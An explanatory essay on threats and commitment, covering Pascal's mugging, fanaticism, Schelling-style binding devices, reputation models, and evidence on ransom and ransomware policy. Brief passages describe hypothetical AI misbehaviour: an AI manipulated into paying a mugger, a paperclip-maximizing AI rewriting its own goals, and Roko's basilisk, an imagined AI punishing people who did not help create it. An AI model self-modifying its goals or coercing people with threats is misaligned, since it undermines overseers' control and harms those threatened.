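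Some readers replied that the possibilities cancel out, since the stranger might be just as likely to kill those people if he were paid. The calculation depends on how much more likely the deaths are if you refuse than if you pay. One commenter thought that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would suggest, while others saw no reason to trust someone who opens with an outrageous lie told for profit. But with stakes this large, the two probabilities would have to be almost identical to cancel out. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he could not satisfactorily explain why, and he worried that an AI built to follow the calculation would hand over the money.

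*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and offers to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected return is 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. A policy of refusing threats would not have helped him, because this was an offer.

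### Ways to avoid paying the mugger

If there is a limit, B, to how bad anything can be, the critical risk for a demand of 10 can never fall below 10/B. A target that gives the mugger's story one chance in a trillion is therefore safe if B is less than 10 trillion. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* raises the question of where to set such a limit. The mugger still gets his money if it is too high. But if it is too low, an agent that has reached the upper limit on good outcomes has no reason to do anything more, and an immortal one might stop moving and starve. Similarly, an agent close to the limit on bad outcomes would hardly care about preventing another catastrophe.

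Another approach is to assign lower probabilities to larger threats. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that a random person's claim to be able to hurt enormous numbers of people has little to do with whether those people will be hurt. Very few people can ever decide the fate of 20 quadrillion others. If the chance of being one of them is about one in 20 quadrillion, and larger threats are proportionally less likely, the expected loss stops growing with the size of the threat. But *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the same reasoning would put the chance that humanity can do anything about global warming at one in hundreds of billions or less, because so many future people would be affected.

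If the probability that a threat is real falls more slowly than the threatened punishment grows, a mugger can still win by naming a bigger punishment. If it falls faster, an agent might reject a deal for $20 but accept the same deal in 2,000 instalments of a penny. Only a probability that falls in exact proportion to the size of the punishment avoids both problems, and it is hard to see why real probabilities would follow that pattern.

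Many people would prefer to ignore tiny probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* supports this with the example of a mugger who has a one in 10²¹ chance of keeping a promise to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives. Someone who accepted such a deal every second for 60 years would accept about 1.9 billion of them and almost certainly never see a promise kept. So the usual defence of expected value, that gains and losses average out over many trials, does not apply.

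Any fixed cut-off for ignoring small probabilities can be exploited. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* gives the example of a man who treats every probability of one in 20 or less as zero. A friend offers him a game with a 20-sided die, in which he wins a penny on any roll from 1 to 19 and loses everything he has on a 20. By his rule he cannot lose, so he keeps playing until he is ruined. If he lowers the cut-off, his friend can use a die with more sides.

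Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, defends a more cautious rule, which permits any option that no alternative stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Tarsney shows that when agents are uncertain enough about how much value the world contains regardless of their choice, this rule supports many of the ordinary gambles that expected value supports. But it does not require them to act on sufficiently small chances of extreme outcomes. The target may therefore refuse the mugger, though the rule also permits paying.

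Every answer may have an unwelcome consequence. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormously better. A timid theory allows an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

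A 90% chance of losing 100 seems worse than a certain loss of 10, and an 81% chance of losing 1,000 seems worse still. If each further step also cuts the probability by a tenth and makes the loss ten times larger, then after 300 steps the chance of any loss is about one in 50 trillion. If every step makes things worse, this remote chance is worse than losing 10 for certain, and the target should accept the loss of 10 to avoid it. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) uses "fanaticism" for the view that, for any bad outcome, some tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme disaster is worse. To reject this view, one has to deny either that every step makes things worse or that a series of worsening steps must end in a worse outcome.

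### Why a policy of never paying doesn't settle it

Committing to a policy changed the answer in the running example, but it does not change Pascal's answer in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022). Later on the day he loses his wallet, Pascal chooses a plan for future muggings and resolves to stick to it whatever he thinks at the time. But he judges the plan by the same values and probabilities as before, so the plan with the highest expected value is still to pay whenever the promised reward multiplied by its probability exceeds the value of the wallet.

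Pascal's friend Arnauld suggests that Pascal may misjudge very small probabilities, so his plan should correct for these errors. If he is as likely to make a probability ten times too large as ten times too small, the overestimates add more to his expected gains than the underestimates take away. In one of Russell's models, Pascal should divide an estimate of one in a trillion by 225, so he turns down a mugger who seems to offer a hundredfold return but still accepts a thousandfold one. Worse, a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, so he should adjust it upwards. He therefore plans to reject some muggers who seem unusually honest and to pay some who seem unusually dishonest.

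Commitment achieves so little because a refusal policy is worthwhile only if it keeps the chance that a threat is carried out below the average loss from conceding divided by L. When L is 3↑↑↑↑3, no evidence about muggers could make anyone confident that refusal deters them that reliably. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a proposal with the same difficulty. An AI that wants only to make paperclips is told that someone will eradicate them across the universe unless it hands over a small amount of resources. It might make itself immune by changing its goals so that paying no longer serves them. By its current goals, though, this change leaves the paperclips exposed to the same tiny chance of destruction unless it also makes the threat less likely.

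A target who is known to refuse can usually make ordinary threats less likely. A policy of refusing would also discourage con men from claiming to have magic powers, which gives anyone willing to ignore the remote chance that such a claim is true a good reason to adopt it. For those who aren't willing, the problem is how they value tiny chances of unlimited harm. Some imagined threats, such as Roko's basilisk, a future AI that would punish people who had not helped to create it, raise both this problem and that of encouraging threats by giving in.

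In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Balfour describes a case with no threatener. A stranger in a pub persuades a descendant of Pascal that buying him a pint has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion future lives. The descendant pays, and the stranger then tells him that from now on the future of humanity will mug him, because everything he does has some minute chance of causing human extinction. For example, if he drives to the shop near a diplomatic building, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. A reputation for never giving in to threats would not make that crash less likely.

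## Ways to bind a later choice and have it believed

A policy of refusal works only if the target will refuse when threatened (premise 3) and the threatener knows this beforehand (premise 4). An agent that doesn't trust its own resolve, or expects others not to trust it, can look for a binding device, something outside itself that makes conceding impossible or penalizes it. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have any simple, universal way to commit themselves. They have to use whatever their laws, institutions and circumstances offer.

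### Putting payment out of reach

The simplest device puts what the threatener wants out of the target's reach. A vault with a time lock stays shut until the set hour, even if the cashier wants to open it. Schelling also mentions trucks with signs stating that the driver doesn't control the lock, and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing recorded grades. Traffic police carried numbered tickets that they couldn't erase, so an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer let the driver off.

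The target loses access to its own property, which it may need for an honest purchase or an emergency. If a threat comes anyway, the target suffers the loss of 100 and can't choose to lose 10 instead. The lock also protects only what is behind it, so a robber can wait until the vault opens or demand the cashier's watch.

### Making payment costly

A target can remain able to concede but arrange to lose something extra if it does. In the running example, the target loses 10 by conceding and 100 by refusing, so a forfeit of more than 90 makes refusal the better choice even after a threat has arrived. Schelling's house buyer used this kind of forfeit when he bet $5,000 that he would not pay more than $16,000. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models bargaining on the same idea. In the model, bargainers can commit themselves only because conceding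 brings a loss, and how firmly they can commit depends on what they demand.

A large forfeit is a heavy risk for anyone who may fail. In *Compensating Commitments* (2010), the legal scholars Abramowicz and Ayres propose selling the right to collect it. In their example, staking $10,000 raises a dieter's chance of losing thirty pounds in a year from 10% to 40%. A buyer should be willing to pay nearly $6,000 for the 60% chance of collecting the $10,000, which compensates the dieter without weakening the incentive. Similarly, a target with a forfeit of 95 and a 2% chance of ever conceding could sell the right for about 1.9. But the buyer would profit if the target conceded, and might look for someone to threaten the target.

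A more serious weakness is that the holder of the bet can cancel it. Schelling pointed out that the seller of the house could offer the holder a modest sum to release the buyer. If the holder refuses, the seller can threaten to accept $16,000, which would leave the holder with nothing to collect. Betting with many people makes it harder to get them all to agree to a release. Schelling also imagined firms that would buy similar rights and whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

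A target that publicly pledges to refuse a deal loses reputation if it later gives in. For example, union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2. The leaders then can't accept much less without risking their own positions. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States, which publicly refuses to pay ransoms to terrorists, though the effect of such a policy depends on whether governments keep to it.

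The public has to be able to see both the pledge and the outcome, so a threatener can weaken the pledge by offering to keep the payment quiet. He can also supply an excuse for paying. Schelling advised that when an opponent is ready to concede, a negotiator should help him show that the concession is consistent with his earlier position. A kidnapper could likewise agree to call the ransom a consultancy fee.

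### Agents, silence and secret ballots

Another way to avoid conceding is to send a negotiator who has no authority to concede. Schelling describes two countries bargaining over tariffs on cheese and cars. One of them could get better terms by threatening to raise an unrelated tariff out of spite. But if the other country's delegates are only authorized to discuss cheese and cars, the threat has to wait for another occasion. The delegates would also have to ignore a generous offer on wine. The arrangement fails if the threatener can reach the people who could change the delegates' instructions, so those people have to be unavailable, like a board of directors that can't meet again for several months.

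A target can also make sure that no threat reaches it. A racketeer can't demand protection money from a shopkeeper he can never find. Schelling suggested, while admitting that it might be impractical, that a law could require a kidnapped person's friends and relatives to be confined immediately, so that the kidnapper would have no one to send his demands to. Blocking threats this way also blocks honest warnings and offers of trade. And if the threatener doesn't realise that his message never arrived, he may mistake silence for refusal and carry out the threat. The target therefore has to let people know that it is unreachable before anyone commits to a threat.

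Secrecy can protect a target even if it can comply and is easy to find. A voter who can't prove how she voted has little to gain by obeying a threat. Schelling observed that the mandatory secret ballot protects voters who fear coercion, though it is a nuisance to those who would like to sell their votes. Secrecy has to be mandatory because if a voter could choose to show her ballot, the threatener would insist that she do so.

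This works only for demands that the target can secretly ignore. It fails if the threatener wants money, because he can count what he receives. He may also find indirect evidence of compliance. For example, he could threaten to burn down a village unless his candidate wins there. One vote seldom changes the result, so each villager has little reason to obey unless the punishment is extreme. Suppose obeying would do her 10 units of harm. If the punishment would do her 100, obeying is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of punishment by more than ten percentage points. If the punishment would do her 1,000,000, any reduction above 0.001 percentage points is enough.

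### Counterthreats

The target can also prepare to retaliate. In Baumann's example, Alice threatens to destroy Bob's $10,000, and Bob has a button he can press if she does. If he is certain to press it, carrying out the threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500, and costs him $11,000 instead of $10,000. For the threat to be worth making, she then has to be 71% sure that he will pay, up from 33%.

But Bob's counterthreat has the same weakness as Alice's threat. By the time he has to press the button, his $10,000 is gone, and pressing it would cost him another $1,000 for nothing. If Alice thinks there is a one-half chance that he would press it, carrying out her threat costs her $1,500 on average, and she needs to be only 60% sure that he will pay. If she thinks he would never press it, she needs to be only 33% sure, as before. The counterthreat also makes refusing slightly more dangerous for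 Bob, who should now pay if the chance that Alice will carry out her threat is above 9.1%, compared with 10% without the button.

Baumann also mentions the harsher policy of punishing anyone who makes a threat, whether or not they carry it out. If Bob would press his button as soon as Alice made her demand, she would lose $2,000 and gain at most $1,000, so threatening him would be a mistake even if she was sure he would pay. Alice might respond by demanding that he leave the button alone as well.

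Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, which makes counterthreats more believable. Potential targets can also promise to retaliate on one another's behalf. Schelling suggested that a strong country may sign a defence treaty with a weak one to give up an embarrassing freedom of choice. But other parties can't easily tell whether an agent is preparing counterthreats or threats, and if both sides carry out what they have prepared, the result may be worse than the original punishment.

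### What makes a device credible

A binding device deters a threatener if he can see it, it is in place before he acts, and undoing it is difficult and not worth the effort.

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) describes a game in which the first player gets 1 and the second gets 3 if neither makes a commitment. The first player can raise her payoff to 2 by committing to a move that would otherwise be a mistake, provided that the second player believes her. He can protect his 3 by committing first. If both commit unseen and so fail to convince each other, both get 0.

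Commitments can be mistimed even when both sides are honest. Schelling imagined people who bargain by letter and can bind themselves irrevocably by signing. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they are stuck with incompatible terms. The same problem arises when a target installs a time lock before learning that the threatener has already committed.

Harrenstein and colleagues consider only absolutely binding commitments, because they argue that the possibility of violating a commitment would fatally undermine its credibility. Deterrence does not require this much. In the running example, the threatener stays away as long as he thinks the chance of a concession is below one in 21, so a device with a small flaw can still deter him.

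Once a threat has arrived and the threatener is bound to punish a refusal, both sides want to get rid of the target's commitment device. Without it, the target would give in and lose 10 instead of 100, and the threatener would gain 20 instead of losing 1. The threatener therefore has good reason to help remove it, for example by paying off whoever holds the forfeit. Schelling noticed a similar situation after a threat has failed, when both sides would like to release the threatener from his commitment to punish. They may be unable to, because he has staked his reputation on punishing, possibly his reputation with the target itself.

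### Contracts that the threatener cannot see

A contract with an agent seems to meet all these requirements, but outsiders can rarely read it. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which a proposer divides $6 by offering a responder either $1 or $5. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing. She would accept $1, so he offers $1. Suppose she instead hires an agent who is paid only for rejecting $1 or accepting $5. If the proposer can read this contract, he offers $5.

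If the proposer can't read the agent's contract, changing its terms doesn't change his offer. The responder would like him to believe that her agent is tough, but if he offers $1 anyway, she would rather have an agent who accepts it. He may therefore suspect that she has hired an agent who will. In *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), the economist Michael Katz reached a general version of this conclusion. If everyone knows that an ideal contract is available and that the agent and the employer have the same preferences over income and effort, hidden contracts don't change the game's Nash equilibria, which are sets of plans in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

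Katz also found an exception. Employers often need contracts that motivate an agent or share risks with him, and terms they include only for those purposes can make him tougher towards outsiders. For example, a shop might deduct missing cash from its managers' pay to discourage theft, which would also make them reluctant to hand cash to an extortionist.

Katz's result also allows refusal in the running example. If the target plans to refuse every threat and the threatener plans to make none, neither would gain by changing plans alone, so this is already a Nash equilibrium. But the target would not carry out its plan if a threat came. Koçkesen and Ok argue that a hidden contract can fix this as long as the other side can see that an agent has been hired. In their game, the responder could accept $1 herself for free, so paying an agent makes sense only if she has told him to be tough. The proposer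 should work this out and offer $5.

This inference is weaker outside the model, where people also hire agents for their skill or to save time. A threatener who meets a lawyer can't conclude that the lawyer has orders to refuse. According to the abstract of *Unobserved Delegation*, the benefit of a hidden agent also depends on whether he works under instructions or incentives, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to see the arrangement.

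Even a contract that the threatener has read may no longer be in force, because the target can secretly replace it afterward. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain why this can undermine the commitment. A tough contract works by making someone act against their interests in the situation it is meant to prevent. If that situation arises anyway, the parties to the contract can gain by rewriting it. If nothing hinders them from doing so, the person it was meant to deter expects this and behaves as if there were no contract.

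The contract can survive renegotiation if one party to it doesn't know what has happened. In one of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, a bargainer agrees to pay a third party a fee, which falls by 1 if she rejects the offer she receives. A low offer is worth only 1 to her, so the discount makes her willing to reject it. If she gets a low offer, she and the third party would both do better if she accepted it and paid slightly less than the full fee. But he can't see the offer. He believes it was a high one, which she would accept at the full fee anyway, so he refuses to renegotiate. His ignorance doesn't protect the contract in every game, or if she can prove to him what the offer was.

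The abstract of *Credible Delegation* (Corts and Neher, 2006) describes another remedy, dividing the decision among several separately owned agent firms. Even if the contracts are hidden or can be renegotiated, each firm will accept only certain terms because it knows that the others' contracts may change. A target that uses this method has to share control with several outsiders, who may make it more or less aggressive depending on how they compete with one another.

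### Reputation and the chain store

A target that expects many threats could rely on its record instead of a contract. It could refuse the first few and suffer the punishments, hoping to deter later threateners. Reinhard Selten (1974) showed in *The Chain Store Paradox* that this sensible plan conflicts with backward induction.

In Selten's story, a chain store faces a series of local rivals, one in each town. Each rival decides whether to open a shop, and if it does, the store either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. The store's only reason to fight is to frighten off later rivals. In the last town there are none left, so it will share. The last rival knows this and opens a shop whatever happened before. Fighting in the second-to-last town would therefore achieve nothing, so the store shares there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town.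 Similarly, a target that knows it will face exactly twenty threats would concede to the twentieth, therefore also to the nineteenth, and so on back to the first.

Selten thought that explaining how people really behave would take a theory of limited rationality. Two papers from 1982 explained that behavior with fully rational players. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that Selten's argument implies the next rival will still be certain that the store will share, even if the store has fought every rival so far. That certainty requires everyone to know that sharing is best for the store, to know that everyone else knows it, and so on without end, so a slight doubt is enough to remove it.

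*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives an example in which a chain store faces a rival in each town, and rivals see one chance in 1,000 that it enjoys fighting. A rival gains as much from a shared market as he loses in a price war, so he enters only if he thinks the store is at least 50% likely to share. If he enters and the store fights, the next rival has to at least double his estimate that it enjoys fighting. Ten doublings would turn one in 1,000 into certainty. A store that dislikes fighting will therefore still fight while it has more than ten towns left, because sharing once would reveal its dislike. Rivals foresee this and stay out.

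The threatener in the running example is harder to discourage, because he needs only a very small chance of a concession. Each refusal may therefore raise the next threatener's estimate by as little as a twentieth of its value. If the estimate starts at one in 1,000, it could take 142 refusals to convince everyone, and each would leave the target 90 worse off than conceding.

Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it. They also found that as the initial doubt shrinks towards zero, so does the chance that the store has to fight, but the chance that it deters a rival does not. A reputation for refusing deals can therefore protect a target even if it is almost never tested.

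One concession destroys such a reputation, and Kreps and Wilson suggest that this fragility is also what makes it powerful. A target with many threats ahead has a great deal to lose by conceding even once. They admit, however, that the result depends on what the rivals are unsure about. They suspect that an analyst could get almost any behaviour out of such a model by choosing the right small doubt, and game theory has no rule for choosing it.

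### The strain of extreme punishment

A larger punishment puts more pressure on all of these methods. The requirements below assume that conceding still means a loss of 10 and that the threatener is certain to punish a refusal.

| Loss from the punishment | A forfeit has to exceed | One refusal has to prevent at least | Secrecy fails if obeying lowers the chance of punishment by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
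| 100 | 90 | 9 later concessions | 10% |
| 10,000 | 9,990 | 999 later concessions | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 999,990 | 99,999 later concessions | 0.001% |

The figures for the forfeit are also the amounts the target would gain by undoing its commitment device after a threat arrives. It would then give up almost anything to buy back a bet, replace an agent or find a way around a lock. Its friends and allies have not bound themselves, and they may be just as anxious to pay on its behalf. Many targets also don't have 999,990 to put up as a forfeit, so a threatener has no reason to believe that the risk of losing it would stop them from giving in.

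Extreme punishments weaken reputation even more. Kreps and Wilson show that a store that cares too little about the future gives in to the first rival unless it really enjoys fighting. With the payoffs of the running example, a target that only pretends to be tough gives in to the first threat if it values each later occasion less than 90% as much as the one before. The limit rises to 99.9% for a punishment of 10,000 and to 99.999% for one of 1,000,000. If the punishment would destroy the target, a reputation for toughness can't help it later.

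The threatener can make the same calculations, so the worse the punishment, the more he will doubt that any bond, pledge or instruction can hold. An irreversible device is the most likely to convince him. A target that has burned its money, for example, can't hand it over. But if the threatener doesn't know the money is gone and makes his threat, the target will lose 1,000,000 because it can't pay him 10.

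## What happened when governments refused to pay ransoms

Governments have tried several of these devices against kidnappers. The United States staked its reputation on never paying, and Italy froze the assets of victims' families. Kidnappers have threatened to kill hostages often enough for researchers to tally the outcomes.

### What the models predict

Selten, who devised the chain store story, also modelled ransom bargaining in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976). A kidnapper names a demand, and the hostage's family makes an offer. The kidnapper then either releases the hostage for that sum or kills him. Killing gains the kidnapper nothing, so if he were purely rational he would accept any offer, and the family would offer next to nothing. Selten therefore assumed that the kidnapper may kill the hostage in anger if the offer falls short of the demand. The chance of this rises with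 the shortfall, up to a maximum, a, when the family offers nothing.

*Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates Selten's solution. Let W be the family's loss if the hostage dies, and q the chance that the police catch the kidnapper and the family gets its ransom back. The kidnapper demands a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q), the most the family will pay in full. If W is 100, a is one half and q is one fifth, he demands about 42, the family pays and the hostage survives. Allowing for the chance of arrest, he expects to collect about 33, so kidnapping is worthwhile unless his expected punishment exceeds that. Better policing raises the demand, because the family will pay more if it is more likely to recover its money. His expected takings stay the same, but his expected punishment grows.

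If the family could visibly commit to offering nothing, the kidnapper would risk prison for no ransom, whether he killed the hostage or released him. Selten's game therefore supports refusing in advance, as long as the kidnapper wants only money and knows about the refusal before he acts.

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself not to negotiate. In their game, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects how often attempts at hostage-taking fail. The terrorists then decide whether to try, and if they succeed, the government concedes or refuses. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, listed what a pledge to refuse needs in order to stop such attacks. The terrorists have to believe the pledge and have nothing to gain except concessions, but terrorists often want something else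 as well. The government has to know beforehand what it will lose by refusing, and its security has to be good enough to make attempts fail.

Suppose half of terrorists' attempts to take hostages fail, and each failure costs them 2. If a refusal after a successful attempt costs them 1, they expect to lose 1.5 by attacking a government that is certain to refuse, so they don't attack. But if publicity makes a refusal worth 3 to them, they expect to gain 0.5, and they attack however firm the government's pledge is.

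The government may also find that it can't bear to keep its word. It makes the pledge before it knows who the hostages will be, and some may matter more to it than it expected. Sandler and Arce mention that Israel had a policy of not negotiating but was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974.

### The American pledge

In March 1973, gunmen took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin (Jenkins, 2018, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*). The American no-concessions policy began when President Nixon told reporters at a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The gunmen heard his answer on the news and, hours later, murdered two Americans and a Belgian.

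Kidnappers have since had reason to doubt the pledge. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Other governments have released prisoners in exchange for Americans, and the United States has generally let families and employers pay ransoms. Jenkins, who began studying kidnappings for RAND in 1972, adds that some kidnappers may not know or care about the policy. One database of terrorist incidents lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, including 118 by unknown perpetrators. Most of these perpetrators seem to have been criminal gangs, who didn't mind whether the money came from the U.S. government or a relative.

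*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the strongest evidence that refusal helps. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for making concessions, including France, Germany and Italy. They used a statistical model to identify when the rate of kidnappings shifted and to estimate how kidnappers' successes in winning concessions affected later kidnappings. Jenkins gives the share of cases that ended in a concession.

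| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| The ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimated that kidnappers' successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, quotes Sandler as saying that a government that gets one person back by giving in will have "approximately another one taken". Brandt and Sandler had earlier estimated two or three more abductions for each concession, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

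The table also shows that kidnappers of Americans always had some chance of winning a concession. After 2001, somebody still made one in about one in ten cases. That is about twice the success rate the threatener in the running example needs, so a kidnapper with similar payoffs would have had good reason to take an American.

Kidnappers kept taking Americans. According to Horner, the United States had 84 victims after 2001, more than any other country, though Sandler thought it would have had many more if it had paid. Brandt and colleagues credit refusal with preventing an increase, but the size of that increase depends on their model. Other changes also make the effect of refusal harder to isolate. The United States kept its pledge more faithfully after September 2001, but it also went to war in Afghanistan and Iraq in those years. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were also active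 in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans.

Ransoms can also increase kidnapping by paying for weapons and recruits, even if they don't change what anyone expects. That is a good reason for a government not to pay. But the argument for refusing in advance depends on the threatener's expectations, and we can't tell from a count of later kidnappings how much was due to expectations and how much to funding.

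### What happened to the hostages

New America, a Washington think tank, reached a much less favourable conclusion. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage from 2001 onwards. The largest groups were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. However, these totals don't account for how many people of each nationality lived or travelled in dangerous places, so they can't show whether an American there was safer than an Italian.

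The link between policy and survival is much clearer. Captors murdered 41 of the 225 Americans, or 18%, and 14 of the 137 Britons, or 10%. They murdered about 4% of the rest. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. In Syria, the Islamic State released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages. It murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity.

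Some of this difference comes from jihadist groups' particular hatred of the United States, which was fighting them, and not from ransom policy. Jenkins cites a finding by Loertscher and Milton, two researchers at West Point, that jihadists killed 32% of their British hostages, compared with 6% for other kidnappers. The British government's policy was the same in both cases, but many of the other kidnappers probably wanted cash, which families and employers could supply.

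France provides a partial before-and-after comparison. After a failed attempt to rescue a hostage in 2010, President Sarkozy promised a tougher line, and France paid fewer ransoms and attempted more rescues. New America attributes a rise in deaths to this change, since 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths came after the failed rescue. But five of those 12 hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisal for real or threatened raids, so the figures don't isolate the effect of refusing to pay. France also kept paying some ransoms, including to the Islamic State in 2014.

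The two sets of findings together allow a rough test of premise 6, that refusing does less harm than conceding. Suppose a country that refuses has 100 citizens kidnapped and 18 of them murdered, as the American rate implies. Suppose also that conceding would raise the number of kidnappings to 187, the highest estimate by Brandt and colleagues. If captors then murdered hostages at the 5% rate for all non-Americans, about nine would die. Refusal would have prevented 87 kidnappings but led to nine more deaths. But if hatred of the United States kept the murder rate at 10% even when it paid, 19 hostages would die, so refusing would mean 87 fewer kidnappings and one fewer death. The answer depends on how much of the difference in murder rates comes from the policy, and neither study establishes that.

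These calculations leave out people who die in attacks that ransoms pay for, and any advantage kidnappers gain from killing a hostage. Jenkins points out that a group with several hostages may kill some to put pressure on whoever is negotiating for the others. Killing hostages whose governments refuse to pay can therefore raise the price for governments that do. In all of these cases the government chose the policy, while the hostages and their families suffered when the kidnappers carried out their threats.

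### Kidnappers who changed targets

When Argentina's government refused kidnappers' demands in the early 1970s, the country's guerrillas turned to kidnapping corporate executives. Companies paid, and according to Jenkins the demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's policy might have looked successful in a study that counted only kidnappings of officials.

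Terrorists have switched methods as readily as they have switched victims. Sandler and Arce report that when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings fell at once and kidnappings rose. Refusing to pay ransoms is a different kind of obstacle from a metal detector, but it could also lead terrorists to switch methods, so a drop in kidnappings alone might not mean that terrorism had fallen overall.

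Brazil gave in to the kidnappers of foreign diplomats, releasing 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador after his abduction that December. Uruguay refused, and its guerrillas kept kidnapping people, often for publicity. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina. Jenkins attributes this to all three governments brutally destroying the groups responsible, not to their policies on concessions. He considers the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it.

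### Italy freezes the family's money

When a government refuses to pay a ransom, the victim's family may still be free to pay it. In March 1991 Italy tried to prevent this with a law that required the authorities to freeze the family's assets. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) explains that the authorities could already freeze assets at their discretion, and that the law also restricted kidnapping insurance. The freeze resembled a time lock in that it put money out of the family's reach, but the state controlled it and the family had not asked for it.

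Kidnapping for ransom almost disappeared from Italy, but most of the decline came before the law. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study of the Calabrian mafia, counts an average of 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984 and about ten a year from 1985 to 1994. The mafia had been moving into the cocaine trade, which was safer and paid better. Barbieri and Mete treat the freezing of assets as only one of several causes, and also give considerable weight to police conduct and to growing political pressure to protect victims' lives.

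Detotto and colleagues studied how long 134 kidnapping victims in Sardinia were held between 1960 and 2010. Captivity ranged from one day to 325 and averaged just under two months. It was significantly shorter after the 1991 law. This fits their model, in which a kidnapper weighs the risk of waiting another day against the extra money the family might raise. If the family can't raise any more, he has less reason to wait.

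However, the sample includes only survivors and leaves out 28 victims who died. After 1991, some kidnappers may have killed hostages whom they would previously have held for months while the family sold land. Leaving those hostages out of the data would shorten the average captivity, even though the law had made kidnapping deadlier. The study doesn't show that this happened, but it couldn't have, because it looked only at survivors.

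Punishing kidnappers more severely carried a similar danger. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) examined Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012 and found that deaths became more common when the penalty for kidnapping rose. A kidnapper who already faced a very long sentence had less to lose by killing the hostage. Death rates fell when Italy later increased the penalty for murder. These laws all changed within a few decades, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate.

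*Ransom Kidnapping*, by the same three economists (Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, 2019), concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may affect how long hostages are held and how many die. Jenkins is more doubtful about banning payment, which Italy and Colombia tried for a time with little apparent effect. A ban may just lead desperate relatives to negotiate in secret and make them criminals.

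### Ransomware

Ransomware criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) applies Selten's game to this crime, with W as the value of the files to their owner. A victim with a good backup has a W close to zero and little reason to pay. Suppose the attacker has no fear of arrest, a is one half, and dealing with a victim who pays costs him $10. By the paper's formula, he gains nothing by attacking anyone whose files are worth less than $30 to them.

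Refusing to pay deters ransomware less than it deters kidnapping. A kidnapper has to harm the hostage to carry out his threat, while a ransomware attacker only has to leave the files locked. He loses almost nothing when a victim refuses, so he can profit even if very few pay. Estimates of the share of victims who paid the makers of CryptoLocker, an early and successful example, range from 2% to 40%. Even at 2%, a $300 ransom brings in an average of $6 per infected computer.

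An attacker also can't always tell in advance who will pay. Suppose one victim in five has files worth $10,000 and the rest have files worth $1,000. In the model by Cartwright and colleagues, his most profitable price is about $3,300 if a is one half, which only the first group will pay. At that price, the other four victims in five lose their files, even though he hasn't misjudged them.
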